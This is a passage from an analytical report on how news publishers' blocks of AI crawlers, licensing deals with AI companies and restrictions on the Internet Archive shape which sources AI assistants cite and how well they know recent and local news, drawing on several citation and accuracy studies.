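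A growing number of deals cover only the right to display a publisher's work. These deals don't reverse a training opt-out, because displaying text doesn't change the knowledge stored in a model's weights. A user who sees a paper quoted in ChatGPT could easily assume that the model had learned from it.

### Opening the door to one company

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. The six titles have four owners, including News Corp, which publishes the first three, and Axel Springer, which publishes Bild. All four owners had deals with OpenAI.

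The Washington Post's robots.txt file may permit more than its deal with OpenAI does. The announcement covers summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT. If the file allows GPTBot as well as OpenAI's search crawler, it also permits OpenAI to collect the Post's articles for training.

Other sales don't show up in robots.txt because the publisher delivers the articles itself. AP sends Google a live feed for Gemini, and Agence France-Presse gives the French developer Mistral all its text stories in six languages. Le Monde had already signed with Perplexity when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti listed it among the newspapers that allowed only OpenAI's crawlers. An outlet that appears in an audit to block AI companies may therefore be supplying several of them.

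Some publishers with licensing deals were blocking few or no AI crawlers. The Independent, which has a deal with Perplexity, and Fox News, which has one with Meta, allowed every AI crawler that BuzzStream checked. Such deals may reduce the buyer's legal risk or give it a better feed, but they don't restore text that an opt-out had removed.

### How sellers compare with outlets that refuse

No public dataset matches deals with robots.txt refusals. A small tally from Press Gazette's tracker, as it stood at the end of May 2026, gives a rough picture of the 17 news publishers with OpenAI content deals:

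| Home country | Publishers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AP, News Corp, Dotdash Meredith, The Atlantic, Vox Media, Time, Condé Nast, Hearst, Axios, Washington Post | 10 |
| United Kingdom | Financial Times, Future, Guardian | 3 |
| Germany, France, Spain, Norway | Axel Springer, Le Monde, Prisa, Schibsted | 4 |

Thirteen of the 17 publish mainly in English, and none is based in Africa, Asia or Latin America, though the tracker had not yet recorded the deal with Brazil's Folha. Most of the 17 are national or international brands. The clearest exceptions are Hearst, whose deal covers 40 newspapers, including the Houston Chronicle; Axios, which used OpenAI's money to open newsrooms in four more American cities; and News Corp, which includes city papers in Australia. None of the 17 is an independent local newspaper.

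The tally omits unannounced deals and counts a large publishing group as one seller. It also assigns each group to a single country, so it doesn't show News Corp's British and Australian titles or Axel Springer's American ones under those countries.

Far more outlets refuse OpenAI than sell to it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of 3,668 rated news outlets, or about 1,250, barred GPTBot. Both sellers and refusers include large, reputable outlets, and popular and accurate outlets are especially likely to refuse. The groups differ among smaller titles, hundreds of which refuse and have no known deal. *Platforms and Publishers* lists 704 brands with deals across all buyers, equal to only 7% of the 9,611 news and media publishers in Zhu's audit. That percentage is a rough guide because the two lists use different definitions.

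A comparison by country or language is harder, because the accuracy ratings used in the audits mostly cover English-language outlets. Lawsuits give some idea of which publishers lack a deal with OpenAI. The plaintiffs include most of Canada's large news organisations, several Indian publishers, and 17 American regional papers that the investment firm Alden Global Capital owns or manages. A body representing Danish publishers is also taking OpenAI to court, and says the company declined to negotiate meaningfully.

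How OpenAI chooses its partners is unclear. In a leaked pitch to publishers, it referred to "select, high-quality editorial partners", but CJR noted in 2024 that nobody outside the company knew how it judged quality. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the worst position because they lack the lawyers that big publishers have and, unlike small publishers, want more than for people to find them. Signing them one by one is also slow, which is the argument for the collective licensing that Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* describes.

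Other buyers have chosen a wider range of publishers. Perplexity's partners include two Japanese publishers, the Texas Tribune, the regional chain Lee Enterprises, and Gannett, which has more than 200 local American titles. Google is paying or working with outlets in India, Indonesia, Argentina and South Korea, though Press Gazette notes that Google's payments to publishers are not for licences. According to Voorhees in *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News*, Apple's list of publishers includes the BBC, Radio New Zealand, South Korea's Chosun Daily, and Canada's Globe and Mail and Postmedia. Both Canadian publishers are suing OpenAI.

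### Which AI companies can fill the gap

OpenAI's licensing deals can fill much of the gap that opt-outs leave among famous American and European publications, at least when ChatGPT searches the web. Its announced rights to train on articles come mainly from contracts it signed before June 2024. Because other sites republish the same material, the deals probably add less to its models' knowledge than the prices suggest, except for exclusives and archive articles that never reached the open web.

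Amazon has the clearest public right to train on the New York Times, and its deal with Reach adds British regional papers. Meta has deals with a broad set of American publishers. Davies says the December 2025 deals were meant to bring the publishers' content into Llama, Meta's language model, while Press Gazette describes them as a way to add real-time content to Meta's assistant. People Inc., formerly Dotdash Meredith, calls its contract with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", which doesn't make clear which of these uses it covers.

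Microsoft is building a marketplace where publishers earn money each time an AI product uses their articles. AP has joined it, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. Payment by use could make small publishers worth licensing from, since the buyer doesn't have to commit to a large fee in advance.

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic has filled almost none of the gap, because its only known news contract covers election results. Developers who depend on Common Crawl are even worse off, because a publisher's contract with OpenAI adds nothing to a public archive.

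If one of Gannett's local papers reported a vote on a swimming pool, Perplexity could show the story under its contract with Gannett. Meta also has a deal with Gannett and might be able to show it too. OpenAI has no announced deal with Gannett, so it would need an openly accessible copy. If the only report came from an independent weekly that refused AI crawlers and had no licensing deals, none of these contracts would cover it.

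## How blocks and deals change the sources that assistants use

Blocks and deals can change the sources an assistant cites without any new training. A block seems to remove an outlet from the sources used by assistants that respect it, though those assistants can usually find the facts of widely reported stories elsewhere. It is much less clear whether a deal makes an assistant cite a publisher more often, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of citations before and after a deal.

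### Four assistants and 100 British news queries

In October and November 2025, IPPR tested how ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews answered 100 news queries. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. The researchers turned off personalisation and analysed more than 2,500 links. According to Tobitt, they counted only links within the text of an answer, because a link listed at the bottom may not have contributed to it. Google produced an AI Overview for 61 of the queries.

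| Assistant | Top news source | Answers citing that source | Its share of links to news outlets | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Guardian | 58% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | Guardian | 53% | 37% | 0% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% | 36% |

On average, one brand received 34% of each assistant's links to news outlets, about four times as many as the next brand. Some of Britain's biggest papers hardly appeared on ChatGPT. It cited the Telegraph in 4% of answers, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none.

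Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, turned IPPR's figures into a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of each outlet's percentage share. A single outlet with a 41% share adds 1,681 to the score, more than the 1,000 that ten outlets with 10% each would score together. All four assistants scored far higher than search, social media or direct visits to news sites did in Britain in 2017. The comparison is rough because the 2017 figures mostly come from tracking what people read, while IPPR's come from test queries.

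*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found a similar concentration in American data. It analysed over 366,000 citations by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models on a site where people compare AI search answers. About 9% of the citations were to news sources, mostly to a small number of outlets that differed by company. The models rarely cited low-credibility outlets. The quality of the cited outlets did not significantly affect which answers people preferred, so users may put little pressure on a company whose assistant is missing a good source.

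### What the BBC's block explains

The BBC's absence from ChatGPT's sources is consistent with its robots.txt block, which OpenAI says it respects. OpenAI told City AM that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources".

Google is a more useful comparison because one company runs both Gemini and AI Overviews. At the time of the test, a publisher could opt out of Gemini alone, but opting out of AI Overviews meant giving up search traffic. The BBC was missing from Gemini but appeared in over half of the AI Overviews. Google's systems could evidently find BBC pages and rank them highly, so an opt-out explains the BBC's absence from Gemini better than poor ranking does. The two products may still choose sources differently.

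Perplexity cited the BBC more than any other news outlet, although the BBC had blocked Perplexity's crawler and, in June 2025, threatened to sue. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity says that it respects robots.txt and has changed its agreements so that the third-party crawlers it works with do too. A block can therefore fail if an assistant gets pages through a third party.

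Allowing AI crawlers doesn't guarantee that a publisher will be cited. GB News and the Independent both allowed them. In IPPR's test, the Independent was ChatGPT's third most-used news source, but GB News appeared in only 3% of answers.

### Correct answers without the BBC

An assistant that can't use the BBC may still find the same facts in other outlets. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, although it wasn't designed to measure the effect of blocks.

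For 14 days in February 2026, researchers collected the top articles from six BBC services, which publish in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day from each service's articles, 2,100 in total. Each question asked for a specific detail, such as the host city of a round of peace talks, and offered five possible answers. Six assistants answered all the questions with web search turned on, typically within a day of the story's publication. Correct answers received credit regardless of which source the assistant used.

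| Assistant | Correct answers | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Hard to trace |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | Hard to trace |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 0% |

The Gemini models often cited redirect links that hide the page behind them, which makes their sources difficult to analyse.

Claude never cited the BBC but answered nine in ten questions about BBC stories correctly, so other sites must have carried most of the facts. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok cited the BBC more often because its crawling was more permissive, not because its search was better.

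Grok and Claude also differ in their models and search systems, so Grok's 4.6-point lead doesn't measure the effect of the block. GPT-5 hardly ever cited the BBC either, and it scored 5.4 points below Claude. An assistant may also have read a BBC headline or extract in its search results without citing it.

Substitutes were relatively easy to find in this test because other outlets are likely to cover many of the top stories on a BBC service. A local story like the pool vote may not have been reported anywhere else.

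The multiple-choice format also raised the scores. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without answer options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. Grok lost 13 points and GPT-4o mini lost 22, but the assistants' ranking stayed the same.

### When the assistant finds the wrong page

Turning off search lowered accuracy on the questions from the US and Canada service by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing would have scored 20%, so the models' existing knowledge helped, but it did not make up for the lack of current reporting.

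Most mistakes also came from search. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,497 errors. In 38.8% of the errors, the assistant failed to find enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it found a source on the same topic that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source.

All six assistants did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other languages. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language shipping reports gave 10% to 12%, and assistants based their answers on those reports.

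A block could cause this kind of error, because an assistant that can't use the original report may rely on the nearest alternative. But the study didn't separate failures caused by blocks from those caused by weak search. The scoring also treated the BBC's figure as correct, so an assistant could lose a mark for accurately repeating another source's figure for something slightly different.

Suzgun and colleagues then tested what happens when the question itself contains a mistake. They changed a fact in each of 100 questions about real news and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked about six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but one of its tempting options described the nine people who had died. Four assistants that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions did much worse:

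| Assistant | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude noticed more false premises than Grok but gave fewer correct answers. Access to the original BBC report might help an assistant recover the facts. That would fit Grok's result, but a comparison of four quite different systems can't establish it. The questions were also written to mislead, so the scores don't show how often assistants fail when ordinary users misremember something.

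Newer models have since replaced all six. They may find and interpret pages better, but they still can't use a report that their search system can't reach.

### Whether the Guardian's deal explains its lead

The Guardian's lead on ChatGPT could be a result of its deal with OpenAI, which began months before IPPR's test. But the Guardian also has no paywall and may rank well in searches, either of which could explain the lead.

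Gemini is a useful comparison if Google had no deal of its own that favoured the Guardian. Google was already paying the paper through its scheme for UK publishers, according to Ponsford (2022) in *Guardian takes Google cash and signs up to News Showcase*, which estimated the deal's value at over £5 million a year. But the scheme did not set the Guardian apart from its rivals, because every national newspaper publisher in the UK had joined it by March 2023, according to Turvill (2023) in *Mail publisher DMGT signs deal with Google to join News Showcase*.

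IPPR finished its test before Google announced a newer deal that could have affected the results. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* names the Guardian among the first publishers in a paid pilot of AI features, and PPC Land dates the announcement to 10 December 2025.

Gemini cited the Guardian in 53% of answers and ChatGPT in 58%. With only 100 queries, chance could easily produce a five-point gap. The Guardian's share of news links was higher on Gemini, at 37% versus 27%. IPPR's data therefore give little reason to think the OpenAI deal put the Guardian in first place. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because the Guardian might have ranked lower on ChatGPT than on Gemini without the deal.

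The BBC's block may have helped the Guardian more. The BBC led on the two assistants that cited it, and the Guardian led on the two that did not. When one outlet disappears, the others' shares rise even if the assistant links to them no more often. If the BBC has 41% of an assistant's news links and the Guardian has 10%, removing the BBC's links without replacing them raises the Guardian's share to 10 out of 59, or 17%. To reach the 37% it had on Gemini, the Guardian would have to gain about two thirds of the BBC's links. A free national outlet with similarly broad coverage could do that, but IPPR's test can't show whether the Guardian did.

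Reuters and the Independent came second and third in ChatGPT's top four with no announced OpenAI deal. The Financial Times, which had both a deal and a paywall, came fourth. Its place is a better hint that deals matter, because a contract can give an assistant text that an ordinary crawler can't collect.

### Axel Springer on ChatGPT

Signs of a deal's effect are stronger in Germany, where OpenAI's partner Axel Springer owns Welt and Bild. Fink & Fuchs, a German communications agency, describes a study in which the think tank Agora gave five assistants 675 prompts about current news. ChatGPT cited welt.de more often than the other nine sources in its top ten combined. Each of the other four assistants, including Gemini and Claude, cited a public broadcaster most often. That may be because public broadcasters' articles are free to read, but free access doesn't explain why ChatGPT cited Welt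 so often.

Differences between companies' search systems could still account for the result. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing ChatGPT's web interface with the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. They analysed more than 24,000 answers to German-language news queries over five weeks.

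Welt and Bild together received about 13% of references in the web interface but 2% through the API, according to The Decoder. Welt ranked first in the web interface and 61st in the API, while Bild ranked fifth and 158th.

The web interface favoured well-known outlets in general. Public broadcasters, which have no announced OpenAI deal, received 34.6% of its references, nearly three times their 12.2% share through the API. The share of the two Axel Springer titles was more than six times as high in the web interface, so the deal may have had an effect beyond the general preference for well-known outlets. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's contract lets it display Axel Springer's articles in ChatGPT but not in other companies' software. OpenAI has not explained the difference.

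There is also reason for caution about Suzgun and colleagues' results, because they sent their questions through APIs, and people who use ChatGPT's web interface may see a different selection of sources.

Some of the gap between ChatGPT and its rivals may come from blocks. Bild let in OpenAI's crawlers but barred others. If Welt did the same, rival assistants would cite it less, and ChatGPT would seem to cite it unusually often by comparison, even if OpenAI gave its partners no special treatment.

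### A 48% difference that may not come from the deals

The largest study of deals and citations, the *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), matched 129.3 million citations on seven AI platforms with 91 licensing deals. It comes from OtterlyAI and Press Ranger, which both sell related services. OtterlyAI monitors how brands appear in AI search, and Press Ranger distributes press releases.

In June 2026, ChatGPT cited pages from OpenAI's partners an average of 10.2 times each, 48% more than the 6.9 times for pages from other news publishers. For publishers that had signed only with OpenAI, the difference was 112%. Google's partners did slightly worse than other publishers on AI Overviews, and Perplexity's partners did about the same as others on Perplexity (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*).

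Abu-Fadel notes that OpenAI has mostly signed prominent English-language publishers, which assistants might cite more even without deals. The companies tried to adjust for publishers' size by counting citations per cited page. But this doesn't adjust for reputation or subject matter, and pages with no citations drop out of the average. The companies also didn't publish how they chose comparable publishers without deals.

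Nearly half of the citations to licensed publishers went to product reviews, buying guides and "best of" lists. A publisher could therefore be cited often because it publishes many product reviews, even if assistants cite its reporting no more than before.

Across all seven platforms, OpenAI's partners had 46% more citations per page than other publishers. ChatGPT supplied 57.9% of the partners' citations, so the combined figure doesn't show whether they are popular everywhere. A better check would compare the same publishers on the other six platforms alone. If OpenAI's partners were also 48% ahead there, the deals would explain little of their lead.

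BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, while the Associated Press, Google's confirmed partner, received less than 1% of citations from Google's AI products. The contrast is weak evidence about favouritism, because OpenAI has many more partners. Interpreting the 28.5% would require knowing how often ChatGPT would have cited the same outlets without a deal.

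Legal risk is a plausible reason for an assistant to favour its developer's publishing partners. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute told Poynter (2024) that it "should not be surprising" if ChatGPT's search mostly linked to OpenAI's partners, since the deals let the company display news with less risk of lawsuits. He also warned against relying on anecdotes and said the extent of the effect was an empirical question.

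### The missing comparison before and after a deal

No one appears to have estimated the causal effect of a licensing deal on citations. To do so, researchers would need to regularly ask several assistants about the news and record the sources they cite before and after publishers sign deals.

Suppose a publisher's share of ChatGPT's news links rises from 4% to 9% after it signs with OpenAI, while its share on assistants whose owners have no deal with it rises from 4% to 6% over the same period. The publisher would probably have gained about 2 points on ChatGPT anyway, perhaps because it had a big story, so the deal probably added about 3.

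Even those 3 points could have two causes. Many publishers presumably let in the buyer's crawlers when they sign, so citations could rise because the assistant can now reach the articles. The company could also be ranking its partners higher. Looking at publishers that never blocked the assistant would help separate the two causes, because a deal changes the assistant's access to their articles much less.

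Zhao and Berman used a similar method to study blocking, but they measured visits to newspapers' websites rather than citations in AI answers. An earlier version of their paper, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), notes that some publishers unblocked AI crawlers in 2024. Researchers could use similar reversals to test whether an outlet reappears in an assistant's answers after it unblocks crawlers.

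The Guardian's newer arrangement with Google offers another opportunity to test whether a deal changes the sources an assistant uses. Gehan reports in *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing* that Google's pilot promises publishers promotion in Google News and Gemini. IPPR measured the Guardian's prominence on Gemini just before Google announced the pilot, so its figures could serve as a baseline. One repeat test wouldn't be enough, because the sources that AI tools cite "can change overnight", as IPPR points out.

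### Whether assistants cite their partners accurately

A publisher can gain citations and still suffer if the assistant attributes its reporting to someone else or links to the wrong page. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in 2024, it said it had "collaborated extensively with the news industry". Soon afterwards, Tow Center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) tested how the product handled publishers' articles. Abu-Fadel recounts that ChatGPT misattributed and invented sources, including for publishers with licensing deals. The deals evidently did not guarantee accurate citations, but the result is two years old and is weak evidence about current models.

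A 2025 comparison by Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar in the Columbia Journalism Review, cited by Suzgun and colleagues, found that all eight AI search engines tested were bad at citing news. In Suzgun and colleagues' own study, assistants that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro included one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

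In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of the answers, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part. That is much higher than the error rates in Suzgun and colleagues' study, partly because the journalists assessed whole answers for sourcing and context as well as accuracy. They could fail an answer for a misleading source even if its figure was correct, a problem that a multiple-choice test could miss.

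The broadcasters' study didn't compare licensed outlets with unlicensed ones. To test whether deals improve citations, researchers could ask one assistant about matched articles from both groups, then check whether each answer names the right outlet, links to the right article and reports it correctly. They would need to include articles from outlets that block the assistant, because it may cite a copy on another site when it can't reach the original.

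## Coverage of earlier and recent years

Opt-outs leave old copies in place, so they should reduce models' knowledge of recent years more than of earlier ones. If a newspaper reported in 2019 that the council might close the swimming pool, opted out of Common Crawl in 2023 and reported the closure in 2025, Common Crawl's archive could contain the first report but not the second.

### Keeping or deleting old copies

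How far a dataset tilts towards earlier years depends on what its developer does with text from sites that have since opted out. As an invented example, take a group of newspapers that publish 1,000 articles a year. Common Crawl copied all of them until 2023, when the papers responsible for 480 of those articles refused its crawler. (In May 2025, 48% of reputable news sites barred it.)

| What the developer does | Articles from 2019 | Articles from 2025 |
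|---|---|---|
| Keeps every copy | 1,000 | 520 |
| Deletes text from sites that refuse today | 520 | 520 |

A developer who keeps every copy has nearly twice as many articles from 2019 as from 2025. Applying today's opt-outs to old text corrects this imbalance but removes almost half of the 2019 articles. The Swiss Apertus project accepted that kind of loss when it deleted text that had been collected from sites before they opted out.

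An opt-out can keep out old articles as well as new ones, because Common Crawl copies only part of the web and may first copy a 2015 article in 2024. People also continue to write about 2019 in later articles, books and Wikipedia entries, so some of the information a developer deletes remains in those later sources.

Going by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample, deleting opted-out text would remove over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024. The share for the whole dataset is probably lower, because they sampled only the million most visited websites, and popular sites opt out more often. Fan and colleagues lost only 8% when they applied opt-outs from January 2025. News sites opt out more often than most, so deletion would probably remove a larger share of old news.

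Some publishers' refusals are also becoming broader. In May 2026, Dow Jones began disallowing all bots by default on its consumer news sites, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). The Journal's robots.txt now lists more than 60 exceptions, including search engines and three OpenAI bots. OpenAI can therefore keep collecting the paper's new articles, while a start-up that launches a crawler next year will be barred from the start. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites disallow all bots by default, but they include Reuters and several large News Corp papers.

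### Requests to remove past articles from Common Crawl

Some publishers want Common Crawl to remove the old copies as well. The New York Times asked it to do so in July 2023, and later counted at least 16 million records from its websites in the archive. In November 2023, a Times spokesperson said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Two years later, The Atlantic found many Times articles still there, according to PPC Land. The Times then said it understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of the Times content and was working on the rest.

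That is hard to reconcile with the explanation Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), gave in *Setting the Record Straight*. He wrote that the archive's files cannot be edited after publication without breaking their integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the affected pages out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. He denied misleading publishers and said finding no captures in the search tools does not prove the stored files contain none. If so, a developer who processes the files directly could still find articles that the search tools no longer show.

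In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. It demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting protected content from the trade body's members and remove what it already had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

Common Crawl publishes a registry of owners who have asked it to exclude their sites. It includes the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times and News Corp, and one entry from an American trade association covers more than 900 news websites. Common Crawl says the registry is meant to alert users of its data who may not know about the requests. A developer could use it to filter old text, but the registry does not itself remove that text from a dataset.

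Even if Common Crawl completely deleted publishers' articles, copies would remain elsewhere. The Danish Rights Alliance, which also asked Common Crawl to remove articles, points out that C4 contains text copied from Common Crawl and that users downloaded C4 almost 200,000 times in two months. For now, developers can probably still get much of the news published before 2023.

### Publishers that restrict the Internet Archive

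The Internet Archive, an American non-profit library, has saved web pages since 1996 and shows them to the public through its Wayback Machine. In January 2026, Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported that the Guardian, the New York Times, the Financial Times and many papers owned by Gannett were blocking or limiting the Archive. The papers feared that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive instead of from the papers' own sites.

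News publishers restrict the Internet Archive in different ways. The Times blocks the Archive's crawlers at its servers and added one of them to its robots.txt file at the end of 2025, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The Guardian's regional homepages and topic pages still appear in the Wayback Machine. The Financial Times blocks any bot that tries to collect its paywalled articles, including those from the Archive, OpenAI and Anthropic.

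In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted 241 news sites that disallowed at least one of the Archive's bots in January and 382 in May. About 80% of the January sites belonged to Gannett, now called USA Today Co. The increase overstates how many sites changed their rules, because the May count covered additional websites and bots. One bot on the list may not belong to the Wayback Machine, whose director, Mark Graham, says it doesn't use that bot name.

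No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. The Guardian's Robert Hahn was more worried about the Internet Archive's API, which gives software direct access to its collections, and called the Wayback Machine "less risky", according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham called publishers' fears understandable but unfounded. He said the Archive limits how fast visitors can request pages, monitors for scraping and is working with publishers on technical solutions.

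If Graham is right that developers weren't getting news through the Archive, the blocks take almost nothing away from AI models but hurt the people who use the Archive.

### What historians and fact-checkers lose

The Internet Archive cites a Pew Research Center study in which 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. In the Archive's own analysis, the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the pages that Pew found missing, so most of them could not be recovered there even before the recent wave of blocks.

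Newspapers' own archives have gaps too. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the New York Times telling him that the paper had used Wayback Machine material it couldn't find in its own archives. Defunct papers may have no publisher left to ask. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering a part of New York State that has little local news, told petition organisers that he relies heavily on archived articles from such papers.

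Fact-checkers need old versions of pages as well as pages that have been lost. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) describes how journalists use the Wayback Machine to recover deleted pages, compare versions of a website and check what was public at an earlier date. A publisher can keep its own archive, but Fortune (2026) notes that an independent copy makes it easier to hold an outlet to account for revising a published story. If the pool story first blamed the mayor and later didn't, the newspaper's current page may not show the change.

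Research on opt-outs is also at risk. Longpre and colleagues, and later Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, used the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files to find out when sites began refusing AI crawlers. If a site's server blocks the Archive altogether, researchers may be unable to tell when the site next changes its policy.

### Newspapers from before the web

Common Crawl began in 2008, so most printed newspapers from earlier decades never entered it. Whether a developer can train on them depends on copyright and on who owns the scans.

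In the United States, copyright in works published before 1978 lasts for at most 95 years, so in 2026 newspapers from 1930 and earlier are in the public domain and anyone may train on them. Many later papers are also in the public domain because their owners didn't renew the copyright, as the law required for works published before 1964, but a developer has to check this title by title. In most of Europe, copyright in a signed article lasts until 70 years after its author's death, so there is no single cut-off year.

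A gap of roughly six decades separates the old free newspapers from the web of the 1990s. Libraries and commercial databases have scanned many newspapers from that period, and people can often read them with a subscription or library card. That access doesn't normally include permission to copy the whole database for training.

| When a paper reported on the pool | Likely source of the text | Who could train on it |
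|---|---|---|
| 1928 | Public-domain scan | Anyone, if a library has put the scan online |
| 1987 | Subscription database or publisher's archive | A company with a suitable licence |
| 2019 | Old Common Crawl copy | Anyone who keeps text from sites that later opted out |
| 2025, after an opt-out | Publisher's own site | A company with a suitable licence |

Licensing deals can fill the gap for individual companies. The Associated Press licensed its archive from 1985 onward to OpenAI for training, and Meta's contract with News Corp includes archive articles. A university that relies on free text has no equivalent source for those years.

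Models can still know a lot about the twentieth century despite the gap in newspaper text, because books, encyclopedias and later articles cover its main events repeatedly. Models are more likely to lack details that only a newspaper recorded, such as who voted against building a town pool in 1987.

### Accuracy by year

In tests, models know less about recent events than earlier ones, but opt-outs are only one possible cause. A model can't know about events after its training cut-off, the date when its training text ends. It may also have seen less about events shortly before the cut-off, because people hadn't finished writing about them by then.

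*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on events from 2015 to April 2025. The events came from Wikipedia's yearly summaries, and a language model wrote the questions from the sources cited there. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for events from 2023 to 2025. Most models also declined to answer questions about the later events more often.

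Training cut-offs account for much of that drop. GPT-4.1, with a cut-off in July 2024, scored 14 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, with a cut-off in October 2023, across all events, but only 2 points higher on events before 2023. The first big wave of opt-outs also began in August 2023, so whether missing articles made the drop worse cannot be determined from its timing.

The test is also poorly suited to finding such an effect. Almeida and colleagues started with 21,087 events and dropped about 3,700 because they couldn't retrieve a source. Some sources had disappeared, and others didn't allow scraping. The remaining questions come from pages that a scraper could reach and cover events notable enough for Wikipedia, so other sites probably reported most of the facts.

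*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) provides evidence that models know less about the period leading up to their training cut-off. The researchers asked models about the latest occurrence of recurring events and worked out which year each answer implied. Across 18 such facts, the implied years were scattered and often well before the cut-off. A separate test based on verb tenses estimated the cut-off to within ten months, so the models had evidently trained on more recent text than their factual answers suggested. One plausible reason, which would apply even without opt-outs, is that last year's winner of a competition appears on fewer pages than earlier winners do.

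The questions can also change from year to year. *NeoQA* (2025) found that models' accuracy on weekly news quizzes declined between June 2022 and September 2024. It attributes the decline mainly to less useful parametric knowledge, but acknowledges that differences between the quizzes may have contributed. The researchers had to collect the later quizzes through the Wayback Machine, a use that publishers' blocks could also prevent.

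Older facts had an advantage before opt-outs existed. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 models 8,640 French quiz questions, and the models did better on historical questions than on those about the 2000s to the 2020s. Most of that recent period came before publishers began refusing AI crawlers. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopedias and teaching materials repeat older facts more often. The recent questions also included more popular culture, on which the models did poorly. A language model assigned the periods, so some labels may be wrong.

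None of these studies isolates the effect of opt-outs. The tilt towards earlier years is inferred from the contents of training datasets, and nobody appears to have measured it in a model. Fan and colleagues did test facts that had changed over time, but they removed old copies from a dataset that already lacked articles published while a block was in place.

Researchers could measure how far opt-outs tilt a model's knowledge toward earlier years by asking a model with a 2026 cut-off about facts that only one newspaper reported. They would compare papers that refused AI crawlers in late 2023 with similar papers that stayed open. Suppose accuracy fell from 10% for 2022 stories to 4% for 2025 stories at the papers that refused, and from 10% to 7% at the open ones. Recency would then explain about 3 points of the 6-point fall, and the refusals could explain the other 3. To interpret the result,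 researchers would need the developer to disclose whether it had kept its copies of the older articles and whether any licensing deal had supplied the newer ones.

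## Coverage of countries, languages and local news

Publishers block AI crawlers far more often in some countries than in others, so opt-outs could leave models with uneven knowledge of different places. *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, a factsheet from the Reuters Institute, found that 79% of leading American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, compared with 20% in both Mexico and Poland. For Google's AI crawler, the share ranged from 60% in Germany to 7% in Poland and Spain.

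These rates are three years old and cover few outlets. The Reuters Institute checked the 15 most widely used news sites in each of ten countries, so a single site shifts a country's rate by about seven points. None of the countries is in Africa, and the sample leaves out nearly all local papers and small non-profit newsrooms. Those outlets may block less often, since less popular sites generally do. But the factsheet found that the websites of print publications were especially likely to block, and many local news sites belong to printed papers.

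If opt-outs largely determined which countries models know about, the United States ought to be a weak spot. It isn't.

### Facts about Nigeria in five languages

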